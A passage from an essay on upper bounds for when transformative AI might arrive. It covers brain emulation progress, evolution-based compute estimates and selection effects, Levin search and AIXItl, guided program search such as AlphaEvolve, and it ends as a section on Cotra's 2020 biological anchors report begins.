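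That makes 101 correct predictions out of 106, or 95%. Only 14 types had any effect, so always predicting no effect would have been right 87% of the time. The 10 correct positive predictions out of 11 are more impressive than the overall accuracy. But these predictions concern one reflex, and the model was less reliable about which neurons the reflex requires, identifying three of the five that earlier experiments had found. The model's neurons are silent until something activates them, so it cannot show the effect of inhibiting a neuron that would normally be active. It also omits neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole circuits respond.

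The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* describes a similar success in the fly's visual system, where a model accurately predicts which neurons respond to different images. Models of larval zebrafish have reproduced how the fish respond to moving surroundings, but these models often cover only particular circuits.

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems attached Shiu's model to a simulated fly body. The virtual fly walks toward food, stops to groom when it gets dusty, and eats. Eon's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that every 15 milliseconds the program passes sensory signals to the brain model, reads the activity of a few output neurons, and uses it to steer the body. The team chose by hand how strongly those neurons affect movement, and separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The fly's visual input has little effect on its behavior,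 and the model mostly lacks learning and internal states such as hunger. Eon says the result does not prove that structure alone is enough to recover everything a fly does.

Lifelike walking is weak evidence of a faithful brain model. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly body and trained a neural network to translate between the two. The fly walked realistically, even though worms have no legs. All the learning took place in the added network, and the researchers argue that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm model. Shiu's tests are more informative because they compare the effects of particular neurons in the model with their effects in living flies.

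The largest models of mammal brains mainly show how large a simulation computers can run. In November 2025 the Allen Institute in the United States and Japanese collaborators ran a model of the entire mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the supercomputer Fugaku. No one has mapped the wiring of a whole mouse cortex, so the model could not copy a real mouse's wiring, and it did not reproduce a mouse's behavior.

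Hardware would probably not delay human brain emulation if simplified neurons were enough. The *State of Brain Emulation 2025* website estimates that an emulation would need about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and 1–3 petabytes of memory. Five thousand of Nvidia's B200 chips nominally have that speed. Holding the model in memory would take between 3,500 and 10,000 of the chips with the most memory today, which have 288 gigabytes each. Moving data between chips fast enough would also be a problem. If emulation needs level 5 of the roadmap, the speed alone would require about five million chips.

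### Can emulation still bound the arrival of AI?

Sandberg and Bostrom expected partial results from brain emulation to be useful in AI. Engineers who learned how one region of the cortex works could use its method without copying the rest of the brain. Ordinary AI might then arrive before emulation, which is consistent with emulation being an upper bound on the difficulty of AI.

So far, AI has contributed more to brain mapping than it has gained from it. Language models learned to write and code before anyone had mapped a whole mouse brain, much as neural networks learned to predict protein shapes without simulating how proteins fold.

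If better AI makes emulation arrive sooner, a forecast of emulation partly depends on a forecast of AI, which is a problem for the bound. Software that traces neurons doesn't cause this problem, because it already exists. But suppose a forecaster expects emulation in 2045 because they think AI will be doing most neuroscience research by then. AI that could automate most scientific research would already be transformative. The forecast would then imply that transformative AI will arrive before 2045, but only because the forecaster had assumed it.

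The forecaster can avoid this circularity by estimating when emulation would arrive if AI tools stayed as they are today. Better AI could bring emulation forward, but the bound would not depend on it. With today's tools, mapping a human connectome would cost trillions of dollars, and no one knows how to turn the map into a working model. Even if costs kept falling at their historical rate, the cost of the map alone would not fall to $10 billion until the 2070s. That date is later than Sandberg's median, and it does not include the time needed to interpret the scan.

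In 2008 emulation seemed easier to forecast than AI. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that it had a well-defined goal, whereas nobody could measure how far AI was from success. AI has since advanced much faster than emulation, so a bound in the late twenty-first century now matters mainly if progress in machine learning stalls. Even then, the bound fails if there is no practical level of detail below which an emulation can ignore the brain's workings, or if scientists cannot recover the values the emulation needs from a scan.

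## Repeating evolution on computers

Developers could also try to produce intelligence from scratch, as evolution did, rather than copy an existing brain through emulation. Evolution produced human intelligence over several hundred million years through random variation and the spread of traits that led to more offspring, with no understanding of intelligence to guide it. A computer can run the same kind of search, called an evolutionary algorithm, by making random changes to a population of programs and copying those that score best on a test. If developers could run a search as large as nature's, it should find something as intelligent as a human. The computation needed for that search would then be an upper bound on the computation needed to develop AI.

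Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish this argument from a looser one, which says that skilled engineers should soon be able to match whatever blind evolution achieved. The looser argument treats evolution as an existence proof and doesn't estimate how much computation AI would take. Both arguments assume that evolution had a reasonable chance of producing human intelligence on a planet like Earth, which is surprisingly hard to show.

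### Counting the operations

Cotra estimated how much computation all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed. She multiplied the time since the first neurons by the number of animals alive at once and by the computation each animal performs per second.

Almost all animals have neurons, so she dated the first ones to about 600 million years ago, when animals split off from other complex life. That is about 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds, which she rounded to 10¹⁶. For the number of animals she used nematodes, the group of tiny worms that includes C. elegans. Between 10²⁰ and 10²² of them are alive at any time, and she took 10²¹. C. elegans has about 7,500 connections between its neurons, and she assumed that each worm performs about 10,000 FLOP/s. The total is

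10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Animals with large brains add little to this total. Shulman and Bostrom put the human population before farming at under 10 million. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, those people would have performed less than 10²² FLOP/s, under a thousandth of the worms' 10²⁵. A population of seven billion would perform 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, nearly as much as the worms, but humans have been that numerous only recently. Cotra therefore treated the average ancestor as a nematode. She had not studied these numbers thoroughly and expected that more research could easily improve them.

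The calculations below use Cotra's own estimate of 10⁴¹. Commentators sometimes quote 10⁴³, which the wiki page *Moore's Law* gives as Cotra's estimate, or 10⁴⁵, which comes from a separate calculation based on the energy that Earth receives.

Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons instead. They assumed that each of the world's 10¹⁹ insects has 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does, then multiplied by ten to cover other animals, for a total of 10²⁵. Simulating a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s with a simple model, about 10¹⁰ with the most detailed models, and as little as 1 with models that treat groups of neurons together. They estimated that simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would take 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s.

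These figures are speeds, so comparing them with Cotra's total requires multiplying them by the 3 × 10⁷ seconds in a year. The low end also looks like a mistake, because the coarsest models they describe would require 10³⁴ FLOP/s. The table uses the corrected figure. Its last row gives the range in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), as quoted by the AI researcher Paul Christiano in *Superintelligence reading group 3* (2014), an online discussion of the book.

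| Estimate | Speed needed for a one-year run (FLOP/s) | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 3 × 10³³ | 10⁴¹ |
| Shulman and Bostrom, coarsest models | 10³⁴ | 3 × 10⁴¹ |
| Shulman and Bostrom, simple neurons | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Shulman and Bostrom, most detailed neurons | 10⁴⁴ | 3 × 10⁵¹ |
| *Superintelligence*, as Christiano quotes it | 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ | 3 × 10³⁷ to 3 × 10⁴⁷ |

With simple neurons, Shulman and Bostrom's total is about 3,000 times Cotra's. They count about 30 times as many neurons, allow about 30 times as much computation for each, and run the search about three times as long.

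Even Cotra's total of 10⁴¹ FLOP is far too expensive to run. If V100 chips cost $10,000 each and run at full speed for five years, it would cost about $6 × 10²², or hundreds of millions of times what the world produces in a year. According to the blogger Meandering Moose, in *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, Cotra's forecast allowed for computing to become up to a million times cheaper and algorithms up to 100,000 times more efficient. Together these improvements would reduce the cost to about $600 billion. With these assumptions, the evolution anchor taken alone gives a 50% chance that transformative AI is affordable by about 2090, and the chance hardly rises after that.

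### Searching more efficiently than nature

The estimate may be much too high, because natural selection is an inefficient way to search for intelligence. It favors reproduction, which a larger brain can hinder because it uses more energy and takes longer to mature. Where most animals die young, the ability to learn has little time to be useful. Shulman and Bostrom add that much of evolution consisted of contests between immune systems and parasites, and that the same fatal mutations keep recurring. Engineers could avoid all of this, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether that would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

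Cotra makes two similar points. The number of animals alive depends on how many the environment can feed, which is probably far more than the search needs. Survival is also a noisy test of intelligence, since a clever animal can die by bad luck, and developers could design more reliable tests.

Christiano suggested sizes for some of the savings:

- **Gradient descent, up to about 10 orders of magnitude.** This is the usual method for training neural networks. It calculates how a small change in each connection would affect the result and then adjusts all of them together, whereas evolution has to try out changes on living animals. The saving could be as large as the number of connections.
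- **Faster tests, about 5 orders of magnitude.** An hour in a carefully designed environment might reveal as much about a person's fitness as nature learns from a whole life.
- **Better mutations, a few orders of magnitude.** Developers could choose the rate and type of changes and use the past performance of similar programs.

Christiano estimated that $500 billion would buy about 10²⁰ FLOP/s for a year, which was 10 to 20 orders of magnitude short of the range he quoted from Bostrom. The reductions in computation he described could close most or all of that gap. He thought there was a more than 1% chance that a clean theory of evolution would have made the project feasible in 2014, given enough motivation.

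The savings probably do not all apply in full. Taking "a few" as three, they add up to 18 orders of magnitude and would reduce Cotra's 10⁴¹ to 10²³, roughly the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-3, which was not transformative. The savings may fall short partly because gradient descent saves less on small brains. It could save at most about four orders of magnitude for a worm with 7,500 connections, and worms make up most of Cotra's total.

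There is nevertheless strong evidence that engineers can use much less computation than evolution did. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. At Cotra's rate of 10²⁵ FLOP/s, the animals alive at any time together perform that much in a hundredth of a second. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft from a 2023 research program, cites an estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, or about two seconds of evolution. If engineers needed as much computation as evolution, GPT-4 should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons.

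This comparison somewhat overstates the engineers' achievement, because GPT-4 learned from text written by people and so drew on the results of evolution's search. That doesn't weaken an upper bound, because the text already exists and developers can use it. But GPT-4 is little evidence of how much computation an evolutionary search would need to reach human intelligence without human examples.

### Simulating the environment

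Cotra's figure covers only the computation inside nervous systems, but a developer would also have to simulate the environment that nature provided. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, compares this to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which had to keep track of the board as well as run its neural network.

The amount of computation needed to simulate the environment depends on how detailed it must be. Sempere's range starts with the video game Minecraft, which he estimates needs about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, and ends with a planet simulated as precisely as weather services simulate the atmosphere. Britain planned a £1.2 billion supercomputer for that kind of weather simulation. Sempere did not know which end was closer to what evolution needs. Misha Yagudin, who reviewed the post, thought that an environment needing 10% as much computation as the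 brains would be within the estimate's margin of error, while one needing 10¹⁰ times as much would ruin the estimate.

Meandering Moose argues that a true upper bound requires simulating everything down to the molecules, because evolution changes DNA, and neurons matter to it only through their effect on an animal's survival, just as the heart and gut do. He counts 10¹⁰ people with 10²⁸ atoms each, multiplies by a million for other life and the environment, and allows one operation per atom per second for 10¹⁶ seconds. The post gives the total as 10⁷⁰, but these numbers multiply to 10⁶⁰. That is still 10¹⁹ times Cotra's estimate, and one operation per atom per second is almost certainly too few.

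Repeating evolution on a computer probably doesn't require simulating the environment in molecular detail. Shulman and Bostrom think the best environment for evolving intelligence is unlikely to be the one that most resembles nature. An artificial world could reward abstract reasoning and problem-solving directly, and AI programs already learn in very simple worlds such as board games. Cotra likewise expected an environment to need much less computation than the model learning in it.

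Giving the environment as much computation as the animals would only double Cotra's total, and it would be enough for a coarse world the size of Earth. Earth's surface covers about 5 × 10¹⁴ square meters, so each plot of ten meters by ten would get 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, about four times what Minecraft needs. Giving every animal its own detailed world would take much more computation. One copy of Minecraft for each of 10²¹ worms would raise the total to 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP, about 50 million times Cotra's figure.

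But the simpler the simulated world, the weaker the evidence that evolution would succeed in it, because we know only that the real Earth was rich enough. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to work out the simplest world that would suffice, then gave up, realizing that a smaller world would reflect only a guess about what evolution needed. They also report an objection from Jennifer Lin, who reviewed Cotra's forecast. Lin points out that a rerun would need simulated bodies to connect the brains to their world, and a range of possible brain designs as wide as the one available to evolution in nature. Developers do not know how to specify that range.

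### An estimate from sunlight

Ege Erdil proposed a way to include everything evolution did in the estimate, whether or not it happened in a neuron. He starts from the energy Earth receives from the sun, about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, so this energy allows at most about 10⁴⁷ erasures a year. Erdil then cuts the figure by about 11 orders of magnitude, because each FLOP takes many erasures, real systems are far less efficient than the limit, most sunlight contributes nothing to evolution, and Earth is warmer than the temperature he first assumed. This leaves 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years.

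Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical minimum with the efficiency of a human. They reasoned that people turn energy into computation more efficiently than the average patch of sunlit Earth, so the result should still be an upper bound. Using the energy of the whole body, they got 1.79 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, although their results table has 1.67 × 10⁴⁰. They round this to 2 × 10⁴⁰ in their published summary. Using only the brain's energy, they got 6 × 10⁴⁰. Both figures are slightly below Cotra's.

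The close agreement only weakly supports Cotra, because the method as they describe it should give a much larger number. Earth receives about 4 × 10³³ joules of sunlight over a billion years. A human body uses about 100 watts, so if its brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, each operation takes 10⁻¹³ joules. Dividing the total sunlight by the energy per operation gives 4 × 10⁴⁶ FLOP. Erdil's allowance for sunlight that evolution did not use would reduce this to about 10⁴⁴, which is still thousands of times their result. The rest of the difference must come from other assumptions.

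Neither version establishes how much a rerun would require. As Ahuja and Schmidt note, simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself, so even a correct count of what happened on Earth might underestimate what a simulation would need.

### What one success shows

Suppose evolution produces human-level intelligence on only one in a million planets like Earth. The inhabitants of that planet would see that evolution had succeeded, just as they would if it succeeded everywhere, because nobody lives on the other planets to notice the failures. This is an observation selection effect, which means that the evidence is filtered by the need for someone to exist to observe it.

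The effect matters for the bound because a developer might not be as lucky as Earth was. If the odds are one in a million, simulating Earth's history once would almost certainly fail. The developer would have to simulate about a million Earths, which would take 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

Philosophers disagree about what people can infer from their own existence. Imagine a universe with 10 million Earth-like planets and two hypotheses that seem equally likely at first. If intelligence is easy to evolve, it appears on one planet in ten, so a million planets have intelligent inhabitants. If it is hard to evolve, it appears on one in a million, so only ten do.

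Someone who picked a planet at random and found intelligence there should favor, by 100,000 to one, the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily. But humans were bound to find intelligence on their own planet, and philosophers disagree about how to correct for this selection effect.

According to the self-sampling assumption, a person should reason as if randomly chosen from some group of observers, called the reference class. If that class is all intelligent beings that evolved, then on both hypotheses every member lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. Finding oneself on such a planet therefore doesn't favor either hypothesis, and the odds remain even.

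Under the self-indication assumption, people should also favor hypotheses on which more observers exist. If each inhabited planet has about the same population, the easy hypothesis implies 100,000 times as many observers, so the odds become 100,000 to one in its favor. This restores the original inference from evolution.

The self-indication assumption preserves the bound, but it also leads to extreme conclusions. Shulman and Bostrom consider a version of the hard hypothesis in which only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ evolves intelligence. Even if all the biological evidence favored this hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts the self-indication assumption should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it is false. They should also be certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like them, if they gave this any chance to begin with. People who reject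 such conclusions have to look at the biological record for evidence that the selection effect could not have produced.

### Octopuses and crows

The selection effect guarantees that intelligent observers will find intelligence among their own ancestors, but not that they will find clever animals on other branches of the tree of life. Those animals are therefore useful evidence even under the self-sampling assumption. If an ability that humans did not need appears on either 1% or 100% of comparable planets, finding it on Earth multiplies the odds that it is common by 100.

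The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. The human line split from that of crows about 300 million years ago and from that of elephants about 100 million years ago, and both groups include highly intelligent species. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Evolving learning and tool use from a simple nervous system evidently did not require extraordinary luck.

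Shulman describes three possibilities in a slide presentation that are consistent with this evidence. Human intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve from such a starting point. There may instead be a very hard step between the abilities of a crow and those of a human. Or the common ancestor may, by luck, already have had a type of brain that was unusually easy to extend.

The last possibility is hard to rule out, because nervous systems like those of the common ancestor evolved only once. A shared inheritance can make later evolution look easier than it was. Eyes, for example, evolved separately in many animals, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins that an early ancestor already had. The brains of octopuses and crows may also work in ways that evolution could not scale up to human intelligence.

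The first species to reach the human level may usually prevent a second from doing so. People have driven many species extinct, including perhaps their closest relatives, and they occupy the niche that another tool-making species would need. The absence of other species at the human level is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the last stage was hard.

### The timing of hard steps

The dates of evolutionary events provide another test. Researchers call a step hard if it would take longer, on average, than a planet can support life, so a planet where evolution completes one has been lucky.

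Suppose many thieves each have one hour to open two locks, one after the other, by trying codes at random without remembering which have failed. The first lock takes 10 hours on average and the second takes 100, so only about one thief in 2,000 will open both. Those who succeed will have spent about 20 minutes on each lock, with about 20 minutes left over, so their times do not show that the second lock was ten times as hard. If the second lock took a million years on average, far fewer thieves would succeed, but those who did would still have spent about 20 minutes on it.

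Successful planets should show the same pattern, so their hard steps and the time left at the end should all have about the same average length. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the sun's growing heat will probably make it uninhabitable in about 1.1 billion years, so intelligence appeared when about a fifth of the total time remained. If there were n hard steps, the chance of finishing them at least that early is 0.8ⁿ.

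| Hard steps | Chance of finishing with at least a fifth of the time left |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | 2 in 10 billion |

Evolution on Earth therefore probably did not depend on dozens of hard steps. This supports the upper bound on AI's difficulty, because it means that ordinary natural selection accounts for most of the evolution of intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that evolution has very probably completed no more than one hard step since the human and chimpanzee lines separated about 6 million years ago.

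However, the timing does not limit how hard each step was. A single step that succeeds on one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would fit Earth's history as well as one that succeeds on one in ten. The physicist Brandon Carter saw no obvious reason why the time evolution needs to produce intelligence should be close to the lifetime of a star. If it were usually much shorter, most civilizations would appear early in their planet's life, unlike ours. Carter concluded that it is probably much longer, so that most planets like Earth never produce intelligence.

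### The cost of luck

If evolution on Earth was lucky, a developer could compensate with a larger search. Ahuja and Schmidt report Erdil's estimate that this would increase the computation required by at most six orders of magnitude. Erdil based the estimate on Hanson's model of how often civilizations that spread through space arise, in which there are about six hard steps and only one planet in 10²⁰ produces such a civilization.

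Simulating 10²⁰ Earths would multiply the computation needed by 10²⁰. Simulating one Earth for longer would take much less computation, and the simulated sun need never burn out. The chance of completing n hard steps is roughly proportional to the time available raised to the power n. With six steps, running the simulation 2,000 times as long makes success about 2,000⁶, or 6 × 10¹⁹, times as likely. That would nearly make up for the low odds of success, and would take about 2 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP.

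This shortcut works only if the steps are about equally hard. If one step accounted for nearly all the improbability, running ten times as long would make success only about ten times as likely, and the computation needed could rise by nearly the full 20 orders of magnitude. But Erdil suggests that no correction may be needed if the abilities that matter for general intelligence all evolved in the last 10 million years. In the model, the last hard step would typically have come about 300 million years ago, so a developer could start after it. They would then need something like the nervous system of an early land animal as a starting point, and nobody yet knows how to build one.

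### Does the bound survive?

The estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP for repeating evolution is unreliable because it leaves out the environment and assumes that Earth's luck was typical. Simulating the environment might add almost nothing if done coarsely, or many orders of magnitude if done in detail. Under the self-indication assumption, Earth was probably not extremely lucky. Under the self-sampling assumption, evidence from octopuses, crows and the timing of evolution rules out many ways in which intelligence could have been hard to evolve, but does not firmly limit how much computation a rerun would need. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect does not defeat the evolutionary argument, but they doubt that anyone could reduce the computation enough to make a rerun practical.

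The claim that 10⁴¹ FLOP would be enough to train transformative AI by some method is much stronger. Cotra gave it a probability of about 90%, assuming 2020 algorithms and suitable data and environments. She thought 75% was defensible but could not see how anyone would defend 50% or less. She reasoned partly that most experts rarely think about training runs that large, so even they would have little reason to be confident that one would fail. AI has since come to handle day-long software tasks with a tiny fraction of that computation, which makes 90% look reasonable or even a little low.

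Most of this confidence comes from machine learning's track record, and only a little from evolution. Someone who doubted that neural networks would keep improving could not use evolution to reach 90% confidence without also accepting the self-indication assumption or something like it. Even then, the bound would be consistent with transformative AI arriving as late as the end of the century.

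## Blind search through all possible programs

Evolution's search had some guidance, because animals that worked slightly better left more offspring. A cruder plan is to try every possible program until one works, which will eventually succeed if any program would be a transformative AI. The resulting bound doesn't depend on biology or on whether Earth was lucky, but it is by far the loosest.

A computer can't run each program to completion before starting the next, because some programs never finish. In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin published a method, known as Levin search or universal search, that avoids this problem.

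### How Levin search works

Levin search is for problems whose answers are easy to check, even if they are hard to find. For example, it may be hard to find two numbers whose product is a particular 300-digit number, but anyone can check a proposed pair by multiplying them. The computer runs all programs in parallel, checks each one's output, and stops at the first correct answer.

The programs can't all have equal shares of the time, because there are infinitely many of them. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a simple way to divide it. Program 1 gets every second step, program 2 gets every second step of those remaining, and so on, so the computer runs them in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. Levin search instead sets the shares by length. A program of l bits gets 2⁻ˡ of the total time, so a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 and an 11-bit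 program gets half as much.

These shares must not add up to more than 1. The usual solution is to use a programming language in which no complete program is the beginning of a longer one. The share 2⁻ˡ is then the chance that a series of coin tosses would spell out a given program of length l. A series of tosses can spell out only one program, so the shares add up to at most 1.

A single computer can do this in phases. In phase i, it runs every program shorter than i bits from the start, allowing 2ⁱ⁻ˡ steps for a program of l bits. In phase 20, a 10-bit program gets 1,024 steps and a 15-bit program gets 32. If no program succeeds, the computer starts the next phase, which allows each program twice as many steps.

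Suppose that a program of l bits would find the answer, and the computer would check it, in t steps altogether. The program receives 2⁻ˡ of the time, so it will have had its t steps by the time the whole search has taken 2ˡ × t. Therefore

search time ≤ 2ˡ × t.

Restarting the programs in every phase increases this by at most a factor of four.

The bound applies to every program that solves the problem, so the limit is set by the program with the smallest value of 2ˡ × t, which may not be the shortest. A 20-bit program that takes 10¹² steps gives a limit of about 10¹⁸ steps, while a 40-bit program that takes 1,000 steps gives about 10¹⁵.

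Theorists value this result because the factor 2ˡ stays the same however large the problem gets. Someone who used Levin search to factor larger and larger numbers would never need more than a fixed multiple of the time taken by the fastest possible factoring program, even without knowing what that program was. But the multiple can be enormous. Hutter warns that the notation computer scientists use for running times can be severely misleading, since it treats 10⁴² as just another constant.

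### How large the factor is

The table shows how much computation is needed to find a program that takes a billion steps to run and check. A generous estimate of all the computing ever done is 10³¹ operations, which ten million B200 chips would perform in about 16 years at full speed.

| Program length | About as long as | Factor 2ˡ | Search time in steps | Compared with all computing so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
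| 20 bits | 2 or 3 characters of text | 10⁶ | 10¹⁵ | A tiny fraction |
| 100 bits | 12 characters | 10³⁰ | 10³⁹ | 100 million times as much |
| 1,000 bits | 125 characters | 10³⁰¹ | 10³¹⁰ | 10²⁷⁹ times as much |
| 6 billion bits | The human genome | 1 followed by 1.8 billion zeros | About the same | About the same |

One B200 could do the 20-bit search in half a second. The 100-bit search is already infeasible, even though 100 bits is only about 12 characters, and few useful programs are that short.

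The length of the human genome is a natural guess at the length of a program that could grow into a human mind. The genome has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, or 6 billion bits. The true length could be shorter, since much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain, or longer, since a simulation would also need the chemistry that turns genes into a body. This makes little practical difference, because even if only 1% of the genome were needed, the number of possible programs would still have 18 million digits.

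The program's running time matters even less. Thirty years of brain activity at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is about 10²⁴ operations, which would only increase the number of zeros from 1,800,000,000 to 1,800,000,024.

Waiting for more computing power would not help much either. Even if a project could already do as much computation as humanity has ever done, it would need about 500 more years of growth at the current rate of 3.6-fold a year to find the 1,000-bit program. Finding a program as long as the genome would take about 3 billion years of such growth, nearly three times as long as Earth will probably remain habitable.

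Hutter reduced the multiplying factor to 5. His algorithm searches mathematical proofs for one showing that some program always solves the problem within a certain time, and it runs the program with the best guarantee. But finding the proof adds a fixed number of steps, which at least doubles with each extra bit of the proof's length. For a proof of 1,000 bits, it is more than 10³⁰². The method also needs an exact mathematical statement of the problem, and nobody has one for transformative AI.

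### AIXItl

Hutter applied the same idea to an agent, a system that chooses one action after another in a world it doesn't fully know. An agent can't try the action each program outputs and keep the best result, because each action changes the situation. His algorithm AIXItl therefore compares the programs' predictions.

Before each action, AIXItl runs every program up to l bits long for up to t steps. Each program proposes an action and estimates how much reward will follow. AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate, but it considers only programs proven never to overestimate. Without this rule, a program that always predicted an enormous reward would control the agent.

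Hutter describes AIXItl as superior to any other agent with the same limits on time and program length. He gives its computation time as roughly t × 2ˡ, where l is the maximum program length in bits and t is the number of steps each program can run. With programs of up to 1,000 bits running for a billion steps each, that is about 10³¹⁰ steps per action. AIXItl shows that a very capable agent is possible given unlimited computation, but it doesn't show when anyone could build one.

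### The need for a cheap test

Even with an unlimited computer, Levin search would work only with a fast, automatic test for success, because it has to check the output of an enormous number of programs. The obvious test of a transformative AI is to have it do scientific research and see what it discovers, which could take months. Testing a million programs for one hour each would take more than a century if the tests ran one at a time.

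A quick test creates a different problem, because the search stops at the first program that passes. Suppose the test is an exam of 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The answer key takes 200 bits, so a program slightly longer than that could print the correct answers without understanding any of the questions. The search would almost certainly find this program before it found an AI. Developers could set a longer exam or generate new questions each time, but they would need to be sure that no program simpler than an AI could pass.

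Blind search is useless for forecasting AI because of the exponential factor and the need for a test that takes little compute. The bound is valid in theory, but it doesn't rule out any date that people disagree about.

### Where exhaustive search worked

Exhaustive search can be very useful when the pieces to be searched are small. Suppose an engineer wants to connect several towns by cable and knows the cost of each possible link. Computer scientists call the cheapest set of links that connects all the towns a minimum spanning tree. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm that finds this tree partly by exhaustive search.

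Their algorithm divides the network into tiny groups of about log log log n towns. For each possible layout of a group, it searches through every procedure for comparing the costs of links and keeps the one that needs the fewest comparisons. It then applies these procedures to the groups and combines the results. With a billion billion towns, taking the base-2 logarithm three times gives about 60, then 6, then 3, so each group would have about three towns and the search would add almost nothing to the total time.

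Pettie and Ramachandran proved that no method based on comparing costs could be faster by more than a constant factor. The procedures for the groups use as few comparisons as possible, and the rest of the work takes time proportional to the number of links. Any method needs at least that much time to look at every link.

However, nobody knew exactly how fast the algorithm was. In August 2026, the open-problem entry *Minimum Spanning Tree* still gave only a range for the running time, at least m and at most m × α(m, n), ignoring constant factors. Here α is the inverse Ackermann function, which grows so slowly that it would not exceed 4 for any network that could physically exist.

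*A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song (November 2026), settled how fast a method can be. Its algorithm takes time proportional to the size of the network and makes no random choices. If it uses the costs only by comparing them, then Pettie and Ramachandran's algorithm must also take linear time, because that algorithm is within a constant factor of the fastest such method. Nobody had been able to prove this since their algorithm appeared in 2002.

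The new algorithm almost certainly uses only comparisons. University of Illinois' *Algorithms & Models of Computation* (2020), a set of lecture slides, lists a 1994 method by Fredman and Willard that already achieved linear time by manipulating the binary digits of the costs, and lists the comparison-only version as still open. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says the new result solves a huge problem that had been open for decades, which would make little sense if the algorithm relied on binary digits as Fredman and Willard's did.

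Exhaustive search worked here because the groups are tiny and a computer can test each procedure perfectly by trying every possible order of the costs. A search for AI would involve a much larger problem, and a computer could not test each candidate program perfectly.

### Guided search

Most successful searches use information from failed attempts to choose what to try next. For example, a thief who can feel each dial of a combination lock give can find the digits one at a time. If the lock reveals only whether the whole code is right, a failed guess rules out only that code. The same is true of keys to a well-designed cipher, so trying every key is often the best way to attack one.

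Gradient descent gets much more information from each attempt than blind search does, because it calculates how to adjust every connection in a network at once. GPT-3 has 175 billion adjustable numbers, which take up 2.8 trillion bits at 16 bits each. A blind search for one particular setting of those numbers could take 2 to the power of 2.8 trillion tries. OpenAI trained the network with about 3 × 10²³ operations, or 2⁷⁸. A much shorter program might have the same abilities, but it would have to be under 78 bits, or about ten characters, for Levin search to find it in as few operations.

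Language models can now guide searches for programs too. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses a language model to suggest changes to a program, then runs the new versions and scores them automatically. It includes some of the best versions in the model's next prompt and repeats the process. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method Volker Strassen published in 1969 requires.

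Later systems needed fewer attempts. In September 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI reported that its system ShinkaEvolve had tried only about 150 programs before setting a record on a geometry problem, which was to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. If the winning program were just 1,000 bits long, blind search might have needed 10³⁰¹ tries.

The comparison should also include the compute used to train the language model that makes the good guesses. But even GPT-4's training compute, an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (about 2⁸⁴), is less than Levin search might need to find a single 100-bit program.

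AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve still need an automatic test that takes little compute, so they work best on problems such as matrix multiplication, where a computer can score each attempt. People can sometimes do the checking instead. Aaronson reports that Khanna, Putterman and Song say the main ideas for their spanning-tree algorithm came from the AI model 6.2 Astra, and that they then verified and simplified them.

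Guided search takes far less computation than blind search, but it may not succeed. Gradient descent can stop improving before it reaches the ability that developers want, whereas Levin search will eventually find a program that passes the test, if one exists. No theorem establishes how much computation gradient descent would need to produce transformative AI, so forecasters must estimate it from brains and from the performance of earlier models.

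## The 2020 biological anchors report and its record

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy draws on both brains and earlier models. She estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI with 2020 methods, and when a developer could afford that much. She based the compute estimate on six anchors, biological quantities such as the computing power of the brain or the size of the human genome.

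Cotra released the report as a draft and warned in the post announcing it, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), that her numbers were "very much in flux". One reader compared its role in AI forecasting to that of climate models in climate forecasting, because it modeled the causes of progress instead of just extending a line on a graph. The reader added that someone who thinks data is a tighter limit than compute can still use the method by starting with a higher requirement and lowering it each year at the rate they expect data collection to improve.

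### The size of the model

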